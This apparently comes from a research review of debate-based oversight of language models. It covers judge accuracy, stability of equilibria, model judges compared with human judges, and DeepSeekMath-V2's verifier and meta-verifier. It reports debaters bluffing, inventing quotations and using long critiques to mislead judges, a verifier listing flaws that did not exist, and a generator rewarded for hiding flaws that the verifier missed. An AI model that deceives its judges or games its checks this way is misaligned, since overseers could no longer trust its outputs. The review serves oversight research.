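| Debate | 74.7% | stays near the peak |
| Known answers | 77.3% | levels off |

At its peak, debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the run with known answers. That is a gain of only two percentage points, and the upper end of the gap comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The difference after the peak matters more in practice, since without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training.

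Part of that difference may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show when the judge would have failed at the lower rate.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. A single critique now protected the judge less well, but adding a rebuttal from Alice restored her accuracy almost to the level she had reached in debates with the normal judge. Bob often bluffed, for example by making up quotations from Alice's solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept in a commentary with the same title as the paper that Bob may lie, because only Alice's first answer is used after training. In another test, the experimenters told Alice to give wrong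 answers. Training still brought her to a similar peak accuracy, but an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

The judge's accuracy and Alice's accuracy do not always rise and fall together. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment on easier problems in which Alice improved even though Bob learned to mislead the judge with spurious criticism. Alice can still improve in such cases because training depends on whether correct answers earn more reward than false ones. A judge who accepts 10 per cent of correct solutions and 2 per cent of false ones gives very poor verdicts, but a correct solution still earns five times as much on average. Developers should therefore also track the average rewards for correct and false answers separately, because training no longer favours correct answers if the two become equal.

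### What stable accuracy leaves open

In the debate runs, Alice's accuracy levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training. To find out whether the strategies had settled too, Kenton and colleagues matched each version of Alice with versions of Bob from up to 5 per cent of training earlier or later. At first, later versions of each player did better against a fixed opponent. This improvement faded after about 25 per cent of training for Bob and 40 per cent for Alice, and there were no clear cycles.

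This is some evidence that play had settled, but it doesn't measure exploitability, because all the opponents came from the same run and may share Alice's blind spots. Stable accuracy alone would be even weaker evidence. In the four-step cycle of the checking game, Alice lies in every round, so her accuracy stays at zero while both players keep changing their strategies.

Bob also has a better strategy, writing long critiques, which the rules discourage. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques that misled the judge, and he won on almost every problem. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, accuracy then collapsed. The main runs therefore penalised critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. If training did reach an equilibrium, that equilibrium belongs to a game in which long critiques reduce Bob's reward. A proof about these runs would have to include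 the penalty and show that an honest Bob can make his point within the word limit.

Bob would also have to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and used the known answers to train Bob in two ways. When they rewarded him for classifying her solutions correctly, he learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The theorems assume that a debater who knows the right reply can win with it, which looks doubtful for this judge. The judge may be too noisy or too hard to sway, and the rules of the game may also contribute. The judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct, so even after Bob points out a real mistake in her reasoning, the judge may still have to solve the problem to find out whether the answer is wrong. In the theorems on recursive debate, the dispute instead ends at a claim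 the judge can settle directly.

The plateau has several possible causes. Even with known answers, Alice got 22.7 per cent of problems wrong, so most of her 25.3 per cent error rate after debate training probably has little to do with the judge. Kenton and colleagues do not know whether the remaining 2.6 points come from the equilibrium, the lower learning rate or the use of one network for both roles.

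It is also unclear whether Bob has to adapt during training, as the theory assumes. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not train along with Alice brought no improvement over the baseline. Arcadia Alignment found that picking the most damaging critiques brought almost no benefit over an ordinary critic on coding questions, formal proofs or visual puzzles. On the coding questions, picking the solutions that the judge liked best raised Alice's win rate but lowered her accuracy, and adding an ordinary critic removed this effect.

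The main sample had only 28 questions, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The two findings are compatible if an adaptive Bob becomes useful only once Alice has learned to exploit a fixed one, because sampling from an untrained model would not show that benefit.

### What the prover earns

The soundness theorem for prover-estimator debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues can be turned round to give a lower bound on Alice's accuracy. If she earns V on average against a good enough Bob, the share s of questions she answers correctly satisfies

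s ≥ (V − η) · ρ^(d+1).

With stability ρ = 2, d = 2 levels and a tolerance η of 0.01, an honest Alice is guaranteed to earn 0.125. If she earns 0.11, she answers at least 80 per cent of questions correctly. If she earns 0.03, this lower bound is only 16 per cent, which is no evidence that training has succeeded. If she earns 0.3, the bound exceeds 100 per cent, so Bob is not good enough for the bound to apply.

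In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe their experiment as the first complete test of this protocol with language models. They trained separate copies of small Llama models as Alice and Bob on questions about long texts. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge. They trained Bob in every iteration to bring his probabilities closer to the stand-in's verdicts, and they updated Alice every fifth iteration.

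Neither player clearly improved. With one billion parameters, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and she hardly changed from the starting model. With three and eight billion parameters, Bob's errors still fluctuated widely and Alice's reward stayed near zero.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives and gradient-based training are structurally mismatched, and that small models alone do not explain this. The experiment is too limited to show this. In 100 iterations, Alice received at most 20 updates. Her subclaims often had little connection with the claim they were meant to support. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, Bob's estimates stayed near 0.5 at every level. Against a Bob like that, an Alice who knew whether the last claim was true would gain about 0.5 in the protocol's final comparison. These players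 were therefore not close to an equilibrium, and the theorem only describes what happens near one.

The experiment can't test the payoff threshold either, because Guan and Hou calculated the rewards from the stand-in's labels instead of using the protocol's formula. They recommend checking the stand-in's reliability first, then training Bob alone until his estimates are well calibrated, and only then training both players together. That order would at least show which assumption fails.

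### How sensitive real arguments are

An experimenter can measure ρ for a real argument by reversing each possible set of subanswers, recording whether the conclusion changes, and then computing ρ with the linear program from the section on uncertain parts. There are 31 sets to test for five subclaims and 1,023 for ten, so this is feasible even if a language model combines the answers.

Suppose the conclusion changes when the experimenter reverses the first of five subanswers, or any two of the other four. The program gives the first subclaim a weight of 1 and the others 1/2 each, so ρ = 3. If every split in a three-level argument has this structure, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/27 per debate. It then takes about 120 debates to catch one with 99 per cent probability, and the whole tree has only 125 final claims, so debate saves almost no work even though the argument is more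 stable than one that needs all five subclaims. The protocol fails in practice when ρ^d is close to the size of the tree, even if ρ looks moderate.

A very low ρ can also be a bad sign. If the conclusion never changes, ρ is zero, and this can happen when the model that combines the subanswers doesn't use them. Experimenters therefore need to check separately that correct subanswers lead to the correct conclusion.

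Guan and Hou used the coherence between claims and subclaims as a proxy for stability, but a perfectly coherent argument can still depend on every one of its parts. Kenton and colleagues' protocol does not split claims into subclaims, so their results provide no evidence about sensitivity.

### Replacing people with models as judges

Most of the theorems rely on human judgement, but large training runs need far more verdicts than people can provide. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human judges with weaker AI models. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about little-known developments in science and technology, and the judges chose an answer before and after reading a debate. The study had 507 human participants across five conditions, and about half started with a false belief about the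 general topic.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Consultancy did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 51 to 49 per cent. With about a hundred people per condition, the final nine-point difference between debate and consultancy is little more than one standard error. The study is therefore better evidence that debate corrects people's beliefs than that it works better than consultancy.

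Most models in the table were still more accurate than people after the debate, probably because their training data contained the relevant facts, so the results don't show that people make better judges. They do show that a debate that corrects people may leave a model's errors in place or add new ones. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief about the topic, it was right 13 per cent of the time before the debate and 8 per cent afterwards. That instruction also told the model to change its mind if the arguments were good enough, so the result may partly reflect how it handles conflicting instructions.

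Adding more judges helped people more than models. When groups of people weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 46 per cent before the debate to 65 per cent after it. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not do significantly better than panels of three. In the three-member panels, a copy that alone gave the right answer abandoned it in 26 per cent of cases, while a copy that alone gave the wrong answer corrected it in 18 per cent. The pattern was reversed in panels of different models with different personas.

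A developer who replaces human judges with a model therefore cannot rely on results from people. The developer needs to test the model on the kind of debates it will judge, and repeat the test as the debaters improve. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal find that debate beats consultancy only when the judge is above a certain level of capability. That may explain the result for Gemma, the smallest model in the table. Claude Sonnet 4 may have the opposite problem. Carro and colleagues suspect that it is too close in ability to the debaters for their arguments to add much.

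The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did better, perhaps because it could recheck a calculation, whereas a judge of factual claims has to rely on memory. Carro and colleagues also did not train their debaters, so no debater had learned to exploit a particular judge.

### Training a check on the judge

A developer can also train the judge instead of freezing it. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) used prover-verifier training to try to make a model's output more legible, meaning easier to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language and added a check on the verifier itself.

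The verifier lists the flaws in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended only on how close this score was to an expert's, so it could give a bad proof the right score and still list flaws that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues had experts rate the verifier's analyses and used the ratings to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. When they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also produced these quality ratings, so part of the rise may reflect the verifier learning to get high ratings from it rather than writing better analyses.

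A third model, the generator, writes proofs and assesses them itself. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 76 per cent of the generator's reward, and the quality of the self-assessment makes up the other 24 per cent. When the verifier catches a flaw and gives the proof 0, the generator earns up to 0.24 if it admits the flaw and nothing if it claims that the proof is correct. When the verifier misses the flaw and gives the proof 1, the generator earns 0.76 if it admits the flaw and up to 1 if it claims that the proof is correct. So admitting a flaw lowers the generator's reward exactly when the verifier has missed it.

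To limit such cases, Shao and colleagues kept retraining the verifier on new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verification step checked every flaw it reported. A proof received full marks only if this step confirmed no flaws. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labels entirely, and quality checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. Experts also graded the model's final results. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

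That is strong evidence for the recipe in a field where experts can still check the outcome, but it doesn't show that the generator and verifier reached an equilibrium. The proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 verification attempts, but the same model made every attempt, so an error it consistently misses could pass all of them. A more direct test would be to freeze the final verifier, train a new generator solely to get false proofs past it, and have experts count how many succeed.
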